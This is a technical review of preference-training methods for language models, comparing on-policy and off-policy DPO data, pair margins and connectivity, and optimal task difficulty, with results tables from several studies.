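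Its experiments nevertheless favoured online training. The researchers trained Pythia models to summarize posts, keeping the loss and the number of gradient steps the same, and measured win rates against human-written summaries. In the online versions, a reward model ranked 25 samples per prompt, and training used the best and the worst.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
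|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the original pairs | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Online DPO, samples from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, samples from the DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

In the third row, the samples came from the starting policy, so better coverage from an improving policy can't explain the gain. After switching to samples from an improved policy, the smaller model gained 3.2 points and the larger one lost 1.4. The paper's preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a reward model can learn the task from less data. Online training then searches only among policies that are best under some simple reward model.

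Kim and colleagues' own experiments fit their theory better. With a Pythia model on the same summarization task, on-policy DPO kept improving over five rounds, while off-policy DPO, which reused the first round's samples, levelled off early and then got worse. Llama-3-8B-Instruct started at a length-controlled win rate of 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2. Three epochs of off-policy DPO raised this to 41.3%, while on-policy DPO reached 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% in successive rounds, so on-policy DPO was ahead only after the policy had generated new samples. Its advantage in the summarization test may come partly from having more labelled pairs, because it received five batches of labels while off-policy DPO reused one.

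A learner can train on new samples without changing its reference policy. REBEL, a related method that learns from differences in score, resets the reference to the latest policy in each round. If each round finds its optimum, K rounds with penalty β give the same policy as one round with penalty β/K. In the four-response example, two rounds at β = 1 would raise the probability of D from 0.20 to 0.72, and further rounds would push it towards 1 and the other responses towards 0. Kim and colleagues found that REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that corrected for the resets reached 44.1% and was still rising. These differences are small but in the predicted direction.

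### Responses that sampling won't find

On-policy sampling can improve a learner only through the responses it draws. Eight samples have a 7.7% chance of including response D, which has a probability of 0.01, and a 0.0008% chance of including a response with a probability of one in a million.

Foster and colleagues proved that this is a problem for every method that samples its responses. Their hard case has one prompt and one hidden high-reward response, which the starting policy rarely produces. Unless the learner has labels for a large share of all possible responses, it must either draw about C samples until the hidden response appears or search through possible policies for one that produces it more often. The search takes a number of samples exponential in the number of features.

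Foster and colleagues distinguish between the number of labels an algorithm needs and the number of responses it must sample. Online DPO requests a label for whatever its policy writes, so needing more samples also means needing more labels. Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many pairs from the starting policy but requests labels only for pairs that differ in ways the earlier ones did not. The number of labels then no longer depends on C, but the number of samples still does. Exploring token by token can reduce the number of samples too, under an extra assumption about the form of the best policy, because each next token may be fairly likely even when the whole response is very rare.

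The lower bound does not apply if a person or a stronger model supplies the response. Such off-policy data can include responses that the policy would almost never sample itself, though the policy may still have trouble learning from them.

Kim and colleagues also describe a sampler that does better than pure on-policy sampling in theory. It takes half its data from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, designed before training to measure every combination of features adequately. DPO with this mixture converges in two rounds. The number of comparisons it needs no longer depends on C and is proportional to dR²/ε², where d is the number of features. This is compatible with Foster and colleagues' bound because the designer knows every response's features in advance instead of discovering them by sampling. For a language model, however, designing this distribution would require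 solving an optimization problem over all possible responses for every prompt. On-policy data are therefore not optimal in principle, but developers cannot readily use this sampler instead.

### Margin and connectivity

Two datasets can contain the same responses but pair them differently. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, analysed how the pairing affects a reward model's ability to rank new pairs and identified two factors. The first is the margin, which is the difference between two responses' true scores and corresponds to the pair gap. The second is connectivity, which measures how well the comparisons link the responses that the reward model will later rank.

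If a dataset compares A with B and C with D but has no comparisons across the two pairs, it contains no information about whether B is better than C. Repeating the same comparisons would not help, but a few comparisons between B and C would connect the pairs.

For any threshold k, Pukdee and colleagues proved that

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \Pr(\text{margin} \ge k) \;-\; \frac{\text{constant} \times \text{complexity}}{k^2\,\lambda},$$

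where λ is the connectivity and the complexity term shrinks as the dataset grows. A pair with a wide margin keeps its correct order even if the reward model's estimate is somewhat off. High connectivity makes the estimates themselves more accurate.

In a test on synthetic data with 16 items, connectivity was low when the rejected responses were nearly all very bad, and also when they were nearly all very good. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. In a different test, the items kept their order but their scores were spaced evenly, which moved the closest pairs further apart. This raised accuracy considerably when there were few comparisons, and less when there were many.

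Then they trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all four on UltraFeedback prompts and responses.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the two safety datasets despite its narrower margins, as one would expect if connectivity matters. But the comparison covers only four datasets, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of being tested on its own kind of data. PKU-SafeRLHF also had slightly higher accuracy than HH-RLHF, even though it had about a quarter of the connectivity.

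Under the Bradley-Terry model, labels become less informative as the margin widens. The variance of a label is σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), where Δ is the true score difference. It is 0.25 when the responses are equally good, 0.10 at a difference of 2 and 0.007 at a difference of 5. When the outcome is almost certain, the label shows which response is better but gives almost no information about how much better. This is why Kim and colleagues' error bounds contain a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. They keep the factor small by assuming bounded rewards.

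The analysis is also relevant to pairs in which someone made the chosen response by editing the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry model fits naturally when the two responses are drawn independently. Pukdee and colleagues warn that editing breaks this independence, so the model may not describe the resulting preferences well.

### Success rate and the supply of pairs

On problems with right and wrong answers, such as those in mathematics, a developer can sample N responses and pair a correct one with an incorrect one. This works only if the samples include both kinds. If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of getting both is

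$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N.$$

With eight samples, the chance of getting a usable pair from a problem is 0.99 if the policy's success rate on it is 50%, and 0.34 if it is 5%. The formula is symmetric, so the chance is also 0.34 at a success rate of 95%.

| Success rate | 2 samples | 8 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
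| 1% | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.47 |

*DRIFT* (2026) uses this calculation to define medium difficulty as a success rate between 20% and 80%, where at least 83.2% of groups contain both kinds of answer. As the table shows, the useful range depends on the sampling budget. Hard problems can still supply pairs, but they take more samples. If a developer keeps sampling until both kinds of answer have appeared, the expected number of samples is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, which is 3 at a success rate of 50%, 20 at 5% and 100 at 1%.

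In DPO, the success rate affects how easy it is to obtain a pair but not how much the pair counts, since all pairs start with the same weight. In reinforcement learning, the success rate also affects the size of the update.

### Why reward variance peaks at one half

Many reinforcement-learning methods compare each response's reward with the average for its prompt. The difference is the response's *advantage*. If correct answers earn 1 and incorrect ones 0, a correct answer has an advantage of 1 − p and an incorrect one −p. The mean squared advantage is

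$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p),$$

which is also the variance of the reward. It is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.0475 at p = 0.05, and zero if the policy always or never succeeds.

*Prompt replay* (2026) gives a short argument linking this variance to learning speed. A small training step raises the expected reward in proportion to the squared length of the gradient. The gradient averages each response's advantage times the gradient of its log-probability, so its squared length is at most the mean squared advantage, p(1 − p), times a term for how sensitive the policy is to its parameters. If that term is held fixed, the upper bound on improvement is highest when half the answers are correct. However, the bound does not predict the actual improvement, and the sensitivity term can differ between prompts.

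How sharp the peak is depends on the algorithm and on what one measures. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, samples several responses per prompt and divides their advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) shows that the total size of the advantages in a group is then proportional to √(p(1 − p)). At a success rate of 5%, this is 44% of its maximum, compared with 19% for p(1 − p) itself. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models the change in success rate over one GRPO step and finds it proportional to [p(1 − p)]^(3/2), which at 5% is 8% of its maximum. When the checker makes more errors of one kind than of the other, learning is fastest at a success rate other than 50%, though still an intermediate one.

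*Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) reports one test in which a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned a number puzzle better with a target success rate of 50% than with 30% or 70%.

The argument is weaker if a judge gives graded scores. *SCOPE* (2026) notes that scores between 0 and 1 with mean μ have a variance of at most μ(1 − μ). The variance reaches that maximum only if every score is 0 or 1. If a policy's responses all score 0.5, their average is ideal but their variance is zero. With graded scores, a developer therefore learns more from the spread of scores than from their average.

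### The 85 per cent rule

A different calculation leads to a much higher success rate. Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019), in *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*, considered tasks with two possible answers, such as judging whether a patch of moving dots drifts left or right. The strength of the evidence is Δ, so a large Δ means an easy item. The learner perceives Δ plus random noise and answers wrongly when the noise outweighs the evidence. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the error rate is

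$$\text{ER} = \Phi(-\Delta\beta),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and β is the learner's precision, one divided by the standard deviation of the noise. (This β has nothing to do with the KL penalty.)

Learning means raising β. A learner that follows the gradient of the error rate improves at a speed proportional to the slope of the error with respect to β, which has the size Δφ(Δβ), where φ is the normal density. To find the best difficulty, set the derivative of this expression with respect to Δ to zero:

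$$\varphi(\Delta\beta)\,\big(1 - \Delta^2\beta^2\big) = 0.$$

The solution is Δβ = 1, where the error rate is Φ(−1), or 15.87%. The accuracy is therefore 84.13%, which Wilson and colleagues round to 85%.

| Δβ | Accuracy | Learning speed, relative to the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 73% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 100% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 45% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 5% |

If Δ is zero, greater precision cannot help because the item contains no evidence. If Δ is very large, the learner makes almost no errors that greater precision could remove. The curve is fairly flat around its peak. By the same formula, learning at 75% or 90% accuracy is about nine tenths as fast as at the optimum.

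As the learner improves, the best Δ shrinks, but the best error rate stays the same. Wilson and colleagues calculated that precision grows with the square root of time if a teacher keeps the error rate constant by making the items harder. If the items stay the same, they soon become too easy, and precision grows only with the square root of the logarithm of time. This supports adjusting difficulty more strongly than it supports any exact percentage.

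The optimal error rate depends on the noise distribution. Wilson and colleagues found a rate of 18.39% for Laplace noise and 25% for Cauchy noise, both of which produce extreme values more often than normal noise does. The same calculation with logistic noise, which the Bradley-Terry model implies, gives 17.6%. Across these three distributions and the normal, the best accuracy ranges from 75% to 84%.

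### Why 85% and 50% do not conflict

The two optima come from different kinds of task. In Wilson and colleagues' tasks, a learner can score 50% by guessing, and their formula gives a learning speed of zero at that point. When a language model writes a solution to a mathematics problem, guessing rarely works, and a success rate of 50% means that it produces good and bad solutions in equal numbers. The two optima still differ after correcting for guessing, because 84% is about 68% of the way from chance to a perfect score.

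The calculations also measure different things. Wilson and colleagues look for the item that makes the error rate most sensitive to the learner's precision. The variance argument is about how much rewards differ across the policy's own attempts at a prompt. In preference learning, the closest counterpart to a two-choice task is deciding which response in a pair is better. So if the 85 per cent rule applies there at all, it would apply to the share of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, not the share of problems that the policy solves.

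### Tests and limits of the rule

Wilson and colleagues tested the rule in simulations of three learners: a one-layer network, a two-layer network that classified handwritten digits, and a model of how monkeys learn to judge moving dots. All three learned best at or near the predicted error rate. The two-layer network's test accuracy differed by about 10 percentage points between the best and worst training error rates.

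They also list cases that the derivation does not cover. It treats examples one at a time, and a fast learner that trains on batches may benefit from some harder items. It covers only two categories, so a task with more would need a new calculation. It also assumes that learning changes only the amount of noise, not its shape. A Bayesian learner with perfect memory would have no best order of difficulty, because it draws the same conclusions from a set of examples in any order. In a University of Arizona announcement of the work, Wilson limited the claim to two-choice tasks.

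Later studies of people provide only indirect evidence about the rule. In a 2024 experiment on movement, *Interactive curriculum learning increases and homogenizes motor smoothness*, one group's practice schedule selected tasks by how fast the learner was improving, while another's adjusted difficulty in response to errors. The first group practised easier tasks on average and did as well or better on later tests. This result supports fitting difficulty to the learner, as does the challenge point framework in motor learning, but the experiment did not compare fixed error rates.

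*Using Large-Scale Sensor Data to Test Factors Predictive of Perseverance*, a 2022 study of home rehabilitation, cites success rates of 80–90% as optimal for learning. It also notes that people recovering from a stroke tended to choose a success rate near 90% when they could set the difficulty of a hand-exercise game. In the study's own data, perseverance rose with ability, then dropped sharply among the most able users. This is consistent with boredom when exercises become too easy, but the study measured how long people kept practising, not how much they learned.

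## Experiments comparing a model's own responses with responses from elsewhere

In theory, on-policy data have an advantage when each round of samples is better than the last, and a disadvantage when the policy almost never writes a good response. To see which matters more in practice, researchers compare copies of the same model trained on its own responses with copies trained on responses from elsewhere.

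In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared training methods on small artificial problems and on language models trained with public preference data. On-policy sampling generally helped when the best responses were unlikely under the reference policy. When the reference policy already gave those responses a high probability, fine-tuning on good examples could work well without on-policy sampling. This agrees with the theory of coverage.

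Tajwar and colleagues attribute the result to how each method moves probability. Fine-tuning on good examples raises the probability of all of them, so the probability of any one rises slowly. On-policy reinforcement learning, and some losses that lower the probability of bad responses, concentrate probability on a few good responses, which is faster.

Tang and colleagues (*Understanding the Performance Gap Between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms*, 2024) tested several explanations for the advantage of online methods, including the data, the optimization process, the loss function and scale. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, 2026) object that both 2024 studies overlooked the quality of the reward model that labels the new samples.

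### Two rounds of training in four orders

Sun and colleagues tested whether the better source of responses depends on the model. They trained each model with DPO for two rounds, using either its own responses or a fixed set of outside responses in each round, and tried all four possible sequences.

The outside responses came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, drawn from several language models. The standard version pairs the response that GPT-4 scored highest with a random one of the other three. For the on-policy pairs, the researchers sampled two responses to each prompt from the current policy. PairRM, a small preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, labelled both kinds of pair, so a difference in labellers could not explain the results.

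They measured success with AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 instructions. For each instruction, a version of GPT-4 compares the model's answer with a reference answer, also written by GPT-4. Because such judges tend to favour long answers, the length-controlled win rate estimates how often the judge would prefer the model's answer if length had no effect.

The three main models had received different amounts of earlier training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had gone through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Zephyr, a version of Mistral-7B, had gone through only supervised fine-tuning. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, had no such training until Sun and colleagues fine-tuned it for one epoch. The table shows length-controlled win rates in per cent.

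| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.59 | 8.12 | 5.81 |
| Outside | 27.73 | 20.77 | 5.97 |
| Own | 34.04 | 13.70 | 4.21 |
| Outside, then outside | 27.83 | 23.77 | 6.44 |
| Outside, then own | 40.57 | 33.28 | 4.92 |
| Own, then outside | 36.36 | 22.22 | 5.73 |
| Own, then own | 44.52 | 19.16 | 5.55 |

In the first round, Llama gained 9.5 points from its own responses and 3.1 from outside ones, while Zephyr gained 5.6 from its own and 12.7 from outside ones. After a round of outside responses, however, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own responses and only 3.0 from more outside ones. Zephyr reached 33.28 with outside responses first and 22.22 with its own first.

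Phi-2 got worse when it trained on its own responses, but chance could account for most of the differences among its results. If every comparison were a plain win or loss, a win rate of 5% on 805 instructions would have a standard error of about 0.8 points.

Sun and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B benefited more clearly from outside responses. It started at 5.41 and rose to 9.27 after two rounds of training on outside responses, but only to 5.75 after two rounds on its own. Pythia-6.9B stayed below 3% in every condition. It is about the same size as Zephyr, so size alone does not determine how much a model gains from its own responses.

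### Are there two stages?

Sun and colleagues propose that preference training has two stages. In the *preference injection* stage, the model has learned little about the judge's preferences and rarely writes a good response, so it learns more from varied outside data. In the *preference fine-tuning* stage, it can write good responses and learns more from high-quality data, which it can now generate itself. By this account, Llama was in the second stage from the start, Zephyr entered it after a round of training on outside data, and Phi-2 never reached it.

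Sun and colleagues devised a test to identify a model's stage before training, because the account would be circular if the stage could be identified only by seeing which data worked better. For each of 2,000 prompts, they take two responses from the policy and two from the outside dataset, and PairRM compares each of the policy's responses with each of the outside ones. If the outside responses win more often, the model is in the injection stage. The test takes about 3% as much computation as one epoch of training.

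The test uses several approximations. Sun and colleagues define an ideal distribution whose log-probabilities are the judge's rewards in the Bradley-Terry model. A source of data counts as close to this ideal if its probabilities rank pairs of responses in the same order as the judge. Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a dataset written by many models, so the researchers assume that each source assigns a higher probability to its own responses than to the other source's. The rankings then match whenever the judge prefers the source's own response, so the source's win rate measures the agreement.

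However, agreement about order is a loose measure of closeness, because a judge who prefers a response 51% of the time counts as agreeing with a model that prefers it 99% of the time. In practice, the test measures quality distance, meaning whether PairRM rates the outside responses as better than what the policy now writes. The table shows the share of comparisons that the policy's own responses won.

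| Policy tested | Llama-3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 | Qwen2.5 | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 62% | 40% | 23% | 35% | 22% |
| After a round of outside responses | 66% | 66% | 25% | 47% | 26% |
| After a round of its own responses | 69% | 58% | 23% | 38% | 24% |

The test picked the better source for the next round of DPO in 14 of the 15 cases, which is no better than a fixed rule of using own responses for Llama and outside responses for the other four models. Only Zephyr crossed the 50% line, so it provides the only evidence that a model can move from one stage to the other. The test was right about Zephyr after a round of training on outside responses, but wrong after a round on Zephyr's own responses, when outside responses still helped more.

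Sun and colleagues attribute the error to the low quality of Zephyr's own responses. When GPT-4 Turbo compared these with UltraFeedback's chosen responses, Zephyr's won only 46% of the time after a correction for length. PairRM had given them a 58% win rate against both responses in each UltraFeedback pair. The stage assigned to a model can therefore depend on the judge and on which outside responses are used for comparison. The researchers acknowledge that one policy can be in both stages at once if the judge or the outside dataset differs.

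They also repeated the experiment with SLiC-HF, another loss for training on pairs. The test identified the better source in eight of nine cases. In the ninth, Llama's win rate fell from 28.88 to 12.66 when it trained on its own responses after a round of outside ones. With DPO, the same sequence had raised it to 40.57.

### Variety or quality

Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on the Llama 3 pairs to find out why the two kinds of data helped at different times. The two responses in each Llama 3 pair were about as similar in log-probability as those in Zephyr's own pairs. The table shows how many points Zephyr's win rate gained in one round.

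| Source of both responses | From the original Zephyr | After a round of UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Zephyr itself | 5.6 | 12.5 |

At first, the Llama pairs helped no more than Zephyr's own, which suggests that responses are not useful merely because they come from another model. Sun and colleagues conclude that variety matters in the first stage and quality in the second, but they define variety as the difference in log-probability between the two responses in a pair. Two samples from one model may also be close in quality, so a wider quality gap within UltraFeedback's pairs could explain the same result.

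The experiment also shows that the test is partly at odds with the theory behind it. GPT-4 Turbo preferred Llama's responses to UltraFeedback's chosen ones, so a developer comparing the two outside sources by quality would have picked Llama's, but the original Zephyr gained more than twice as much from UltraFeedback than from Llama's. The test may help a developer choose between a model's own responses and one outside dataset, but it is not a general way to rank datasets.

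### Stronger and weaker outside sources

In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a model closely related to Zephyr benefited more from outside data, as Zephyr did early on. They call this model Mistral-Base, although it too had gone through supervised fine-tuning. For each prompt, they sampled five responses from Mistral-Base and five from the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. A reward model, ArmoRM, picked the best and worst of each five to form a pair. Mistral-Base reached a clearly higher win rate when trained on Qwen's pairs than on its own.

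Both responses in each outside pair came from the same model, so outside data can help without mixing sources. Taking the best and worst of five responses gives a wider gap than taking two at random. This may be why the Qwen pairs helped Mistral-Base more than its own pairs did, whereas the Llama pairs gave the original Zephyr no such advantage.

Wang and colleagues found a small advantage for a model's own responses when the model had already gone through more post-training. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and ordinary win rates on Arena-Hard.

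| Training | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval 2 | Gemma-2-9B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6 | 21.2 | 47.9 | 41.1 |
| Qwen's responses | 46.9 | 35.1 | 65.8 | 54.6 |
| Own responses | 48.1 | 35.2 | 68.4 | 56.8 |

For Llama, the difference on AlpacaEval 2 was 1.2 points in Wang and colleagues' study, compared with 6.3 in Sun and colleagues' first round. Both studies used the same model and UltraFeedback prompts, but Wang and colleagues used a much stronger outside source, a different labeller and five samples instead of two. When trained on its own responses, Wang and colleagues' version of Llama scored 48.1, 14 points more than Sun and colleagues' version. How developers sample and label responses can therefore matter more than whose responses they use.

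Results also varied among strong outside models. Gemma reached 65.9 with responses from Llama-3.3-70B, about the same as with Qwen's, but only 57.2 with responses from Athene-70B, up from a starting score of 47.9. So a source model's strength is by itself a poor guide to how much its responses will help. A smaller Gemma, with 2 billion parameters, did about equally well with Qwen's responses (50.7) and its own (50.4).

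In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) compared a model's own responses with those of a weaker model. They trained EuroLLM-9B with DPO in seven European languages. For each prompt, they sampled 64 responses from EuroLLM-9B, then used the one with the highest reward as the chosen response and the one with a reward closest to two standard deviations below the mean as the rejected response. They repeated the training with responses from aya-3B, which is a third of the size, and tested both versions on tasks such as reading comprehension and general knowledge.

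Training EuroLLM on all seven languages together raised its scores by an average of 0.4 points with its own responses and 0.2 points with aya's, though aya's did better in Danish and Italian. The largest difference came from training a separate model for Italian, where EuroLLM's own responses raised the score by 3.6 points and aya's lowered it by 0.5. However, the Italian score averages only three datasets, and EuroLLM's own responses lowered it by 1.3 points in the joint training.

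Zhang, Basirat and Elliott conclude that the difference comes from on-policy origin, not data quality. Their experiment cannot separate origin from quality, because the only outside source was a weaker model. They also sampled from aya at a temperature of 0.1 and from EuroLLM at 0.7. A lower temperature makes a model's samples more alike, so the aya pairs may also have had less contrast.

### Choosing each side of the pair separately

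A pair can also combine one response from the policy with one from outside. Yan and colleagues compared all four combinations on mathematics problems. They sampled eight solutions per problem from Baichuan2-33B, and GPT-4, given the correct solution, picked the best and worst. For outside data, they used the dataset's own solutions as chosen responses and answers from Qwen-7B, a weaker model, as rejected responses.

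They then trained the 33-billion-parameter model and a related 13-billion-parameter model. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4 gave full marks, which required both the result and the working to be correct. They used SuperCLUE-Math only for testing, so its scores show how well the training carried over to other problems.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | 33B, MATH | 33B, SuperCLUE-Math | 13B, MATH | 13B, SuperCLUE-Math |
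|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | 25.7 | 79.5 | 6.0 | 46.3 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | 29.9 | 80.2 | 7.9 | 52.8 |
| Dataset solution | Baichuan2-33B | 29.2 | 72.2 | 4.8 | 47.9 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen-7B | 28.2 | 74.8 | 4.3 | 41.2 |
| Dataset solution | Qwen-7B | 28.6 | 80.2 | 3.2 | 39.5 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that any off-policy data weakens DPO, but their evidence for the 33-billion-parameter model is mixed. On MATH, the version trained on purely off-policy pairs scored 1.3 points lower than the version trained on purely on-policy pairs, and with 2,000 test problems, each score has a standard error of about one point. On SuperCLUE-Math, the two versions scored the same.

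Only the pairs that combined two sources hurt the larger model on SuperCLUE-Math, lowering its score by 7.3 and 4.7 points. This may be because a model can tell such responses apart by their style, without learning what makes a solution correct. When the chosen response was a dataset solution and the rejected one came from Baichuan, the typical token probability under the 33-billion-parameter model was about 0.24 for the chosen response and 0.70 for the rejected one. In pairs where both responses came from outside sources, the probabilities were 0.28 and 0.32. The result matters because developers commonly pair a reference solution with the model's own mistake.

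The 13-billion-parameter model shows a clearer advantage for the Baichuan pairs, but the responses in those pairs came from the larger model. Yan and colleagues reused them because the smaller model could not produce enough good solutions. They argue that the two models write similarly because they share training data. But the smaller model still learned best from a stronger model's responses, so its result is not evidence that a model should learn from its own. The result is more consistent with the idea that outside responses work well when they are better than the learner's own and the learner assigns them fairly high probability.

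The smaller model did worst when the rejected response came from Qwen, regardless of which chosen response it was paired with. The model assigned these rejected responses low probability, so the squeezing effect would predict this result. The larger model's scores on SuperCLUE-Math do not follow the same pattern.

### Borrowing only the first few words

Wang and colleagues' method, InCo-DPO, raises the quality of a policy's responses while keeping them close to on-policy. A stronger model writes the first two to eight tokens of a response and the policy writes the rest. In one example, the policy refused to answer a prompt requesting a specific event, but when the response started with "A few years ago", it continued with a detailed description.

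Quality was measured with ArmoRM's reward and consistency with WPO's weight, which is close to 1 for a typical on-policy response. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B with Qwen2.5-72B as the stronger model. In the rewriting method, Gemma restated Qwen's complete answer in its own words.

| Source of responses | Reward | Consistency | AlpacaEval 2 after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4 |
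| Qwen | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8 |
| Qwen's opening, continued by Gemma | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9 |
| Qwen's answer, rewritten by Gemma | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4 |

A short opening gave most of Qwen's advantage in reward with almost no loss of consistency. Longer openings reduced consistency further while adding little reward, and win rates were highest with openings of up to ten tokens. The method raised the win rate from 48.1 to 50.6 with Llama-3-8B, and raised Gemma's from 56.7 to 64.0 with HelpSteer2, a different set of prompts.

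The comparison was not entirely even, because Wang and colleagues tuned the learning rate and length of opening for their own method but used settings recommended in earlier work for the on-policy runs. They also sampled their method's continuations at a temperature of 0.6, while the on-policy runs used 0.8. At 0.8, their method reached 70.6, so the lower temperature does not explain all of the gain.

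With rewritten answers, the harm from unlikely responses also depends on the loss. Using WPO, which gives such responses less weight, Gemma scored 75.7 on AlpacaEval 2 when trained on the rewritten answers and 73.1 when trained on the continued ones. The continued answers still did better on Arena-Hard, with 63.7 against 61.0.

### What repeated sampling adds

Iterative DPO is a form of on-policy DPO. In each round, a reward model trained on the original preference data labels the new responses. Any improvement over ordinary DPO could therefore come from the new responses or from the reward model.

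Zhang, Zhou and Cai tried to separate these explanations with Pythia models. They used a separate reward model as the ground truth. It labelled the original pairs and graded the final responses, but took no part in training. Iterative and ordinary DPO started from the same labelled pairs. The researchers also tested their own method, DP3O, which trains only on the original responses but uses a reward model to soften the labels. For example, if the reward model gives the chosen response a 60% chance of being better, DP3O moves its training target towards 60%, whereas ordinary DPO treats the preference as certain.

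The table shows average win rates for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, with correct labels and with a share of the labels flipped at random.

| Method | No labels flipped | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.2 | 40.9 | 19.3 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.8 | 44.2 | 12.8 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 |

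With correct labels, iterative DPO scored 9.4 points higher than ordinary DPO, and DP3O closed half of that gap without any new responses. So some of the advantage credited to on-policy data may come from having a separate reward model, which identified the best and worst responses more accurately than a DPO-trained policy's own probabilities did. The other half could still come from training on new responses.

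Iterative DPO took 2.67 hours to train, compared with 0.92 for ordinary DPO and 1.55 for DP3O. Its results also depended heavily on label accuracy. With 45% of the labels flipped, every further round made the policy worse because an unreliable reward model was used to select the training data. With 30% flipped, iterative DPO still overtook ordinary DPO by the third round.

Sampling new responses during training does not always help. In a small test on Danish tasks, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott compared their usual method, which samples all responses before training, with online DPO, which samples them during training. The usual method improved EuroLLM's score by about 0.6 points, while online DPO left it within 0.2 points of where it started. They suspect that online DPO amplified the reward model's errors. But online DPO used 16 responses per prompt instead of 64, and they describe the result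 as only suggestive.

### Length and the choice of judge

The source of the training responses also affected the length of the models' answers. One round of training on outside responses increased Zephyr's average answer from 824 characters to 1,903, while one round on its own responses increased it to 1,278. Llama's average went from 1,924 characters to 1,605 with outside responses and to 2,014 with its own. For both models, the source that produced the higher win rate also produced the longer answers.

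Each model's better source stayed ahead after correcting for length, so length does not explain the whole difference. But the correction does change whether outside responses appear to have helped Llama. After one round of training on them, its length-controlled win rate rose from 24.59 to 27.73, while its uncorrected rate fell from 24.47 to 22.85.

The grading may also have favoured the outside data. GPT-4 had selected one response in each UltraFeedback pair, and a version of GPT-4 graded the final answers. Although PairRM relabelled the pairs, many of the responses it marked as better were probably ones GPT-4 had already selected. Zephyr's large early gain could therefore come partly from learning to write answers that GPT-4 rates highly.

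Zhang, Basirat and Elliott's results show that the choice of judge can matter a lot. They had two models judge answers from aya-3B before and after it trained on its own responses. In English, Qwen3.6-35B preferred the trained version 55.5% of the time and Magistral-Small 47.4%. In Danish, the figures were 61.0% and 49.3%. The judges differed by 8 to 12 points and disagreed on whether training had helped. By comparison, own and outside responses differed by about one point in Wang and colleagues' experiments with Llama.

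## Experiments varying response quality and the gap within pairs

Responses from another source usually differ from the model's own in both quality and likelihood, so comparing sources can't show which matters. Other experiments vary quality more directly. Some test whether the chosen response has to be better than what the model already writes, and others how much worse the rejected response should be.

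### Learning from two weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if neither is better than its own. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response should then harm the model or at best leave it unchanged, while preference training on the pair should take the model beyond the chosen response's quality.

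They first tested this on something easy to count, the number of bold headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average before training.

| Training | Headings in chosen response | Headings in rejected response | Headings written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 9 | | 24.6 |
| Supervised | 3 | | 4.4 |
| Supervised | 2 | | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
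| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three headings made it write fewer headings, but training it to prefer three headings to two made it write far more. In the controls (the last two rows), reversing the pairs reversed the effect, and pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect, so the increase came from the difference within the pairs.

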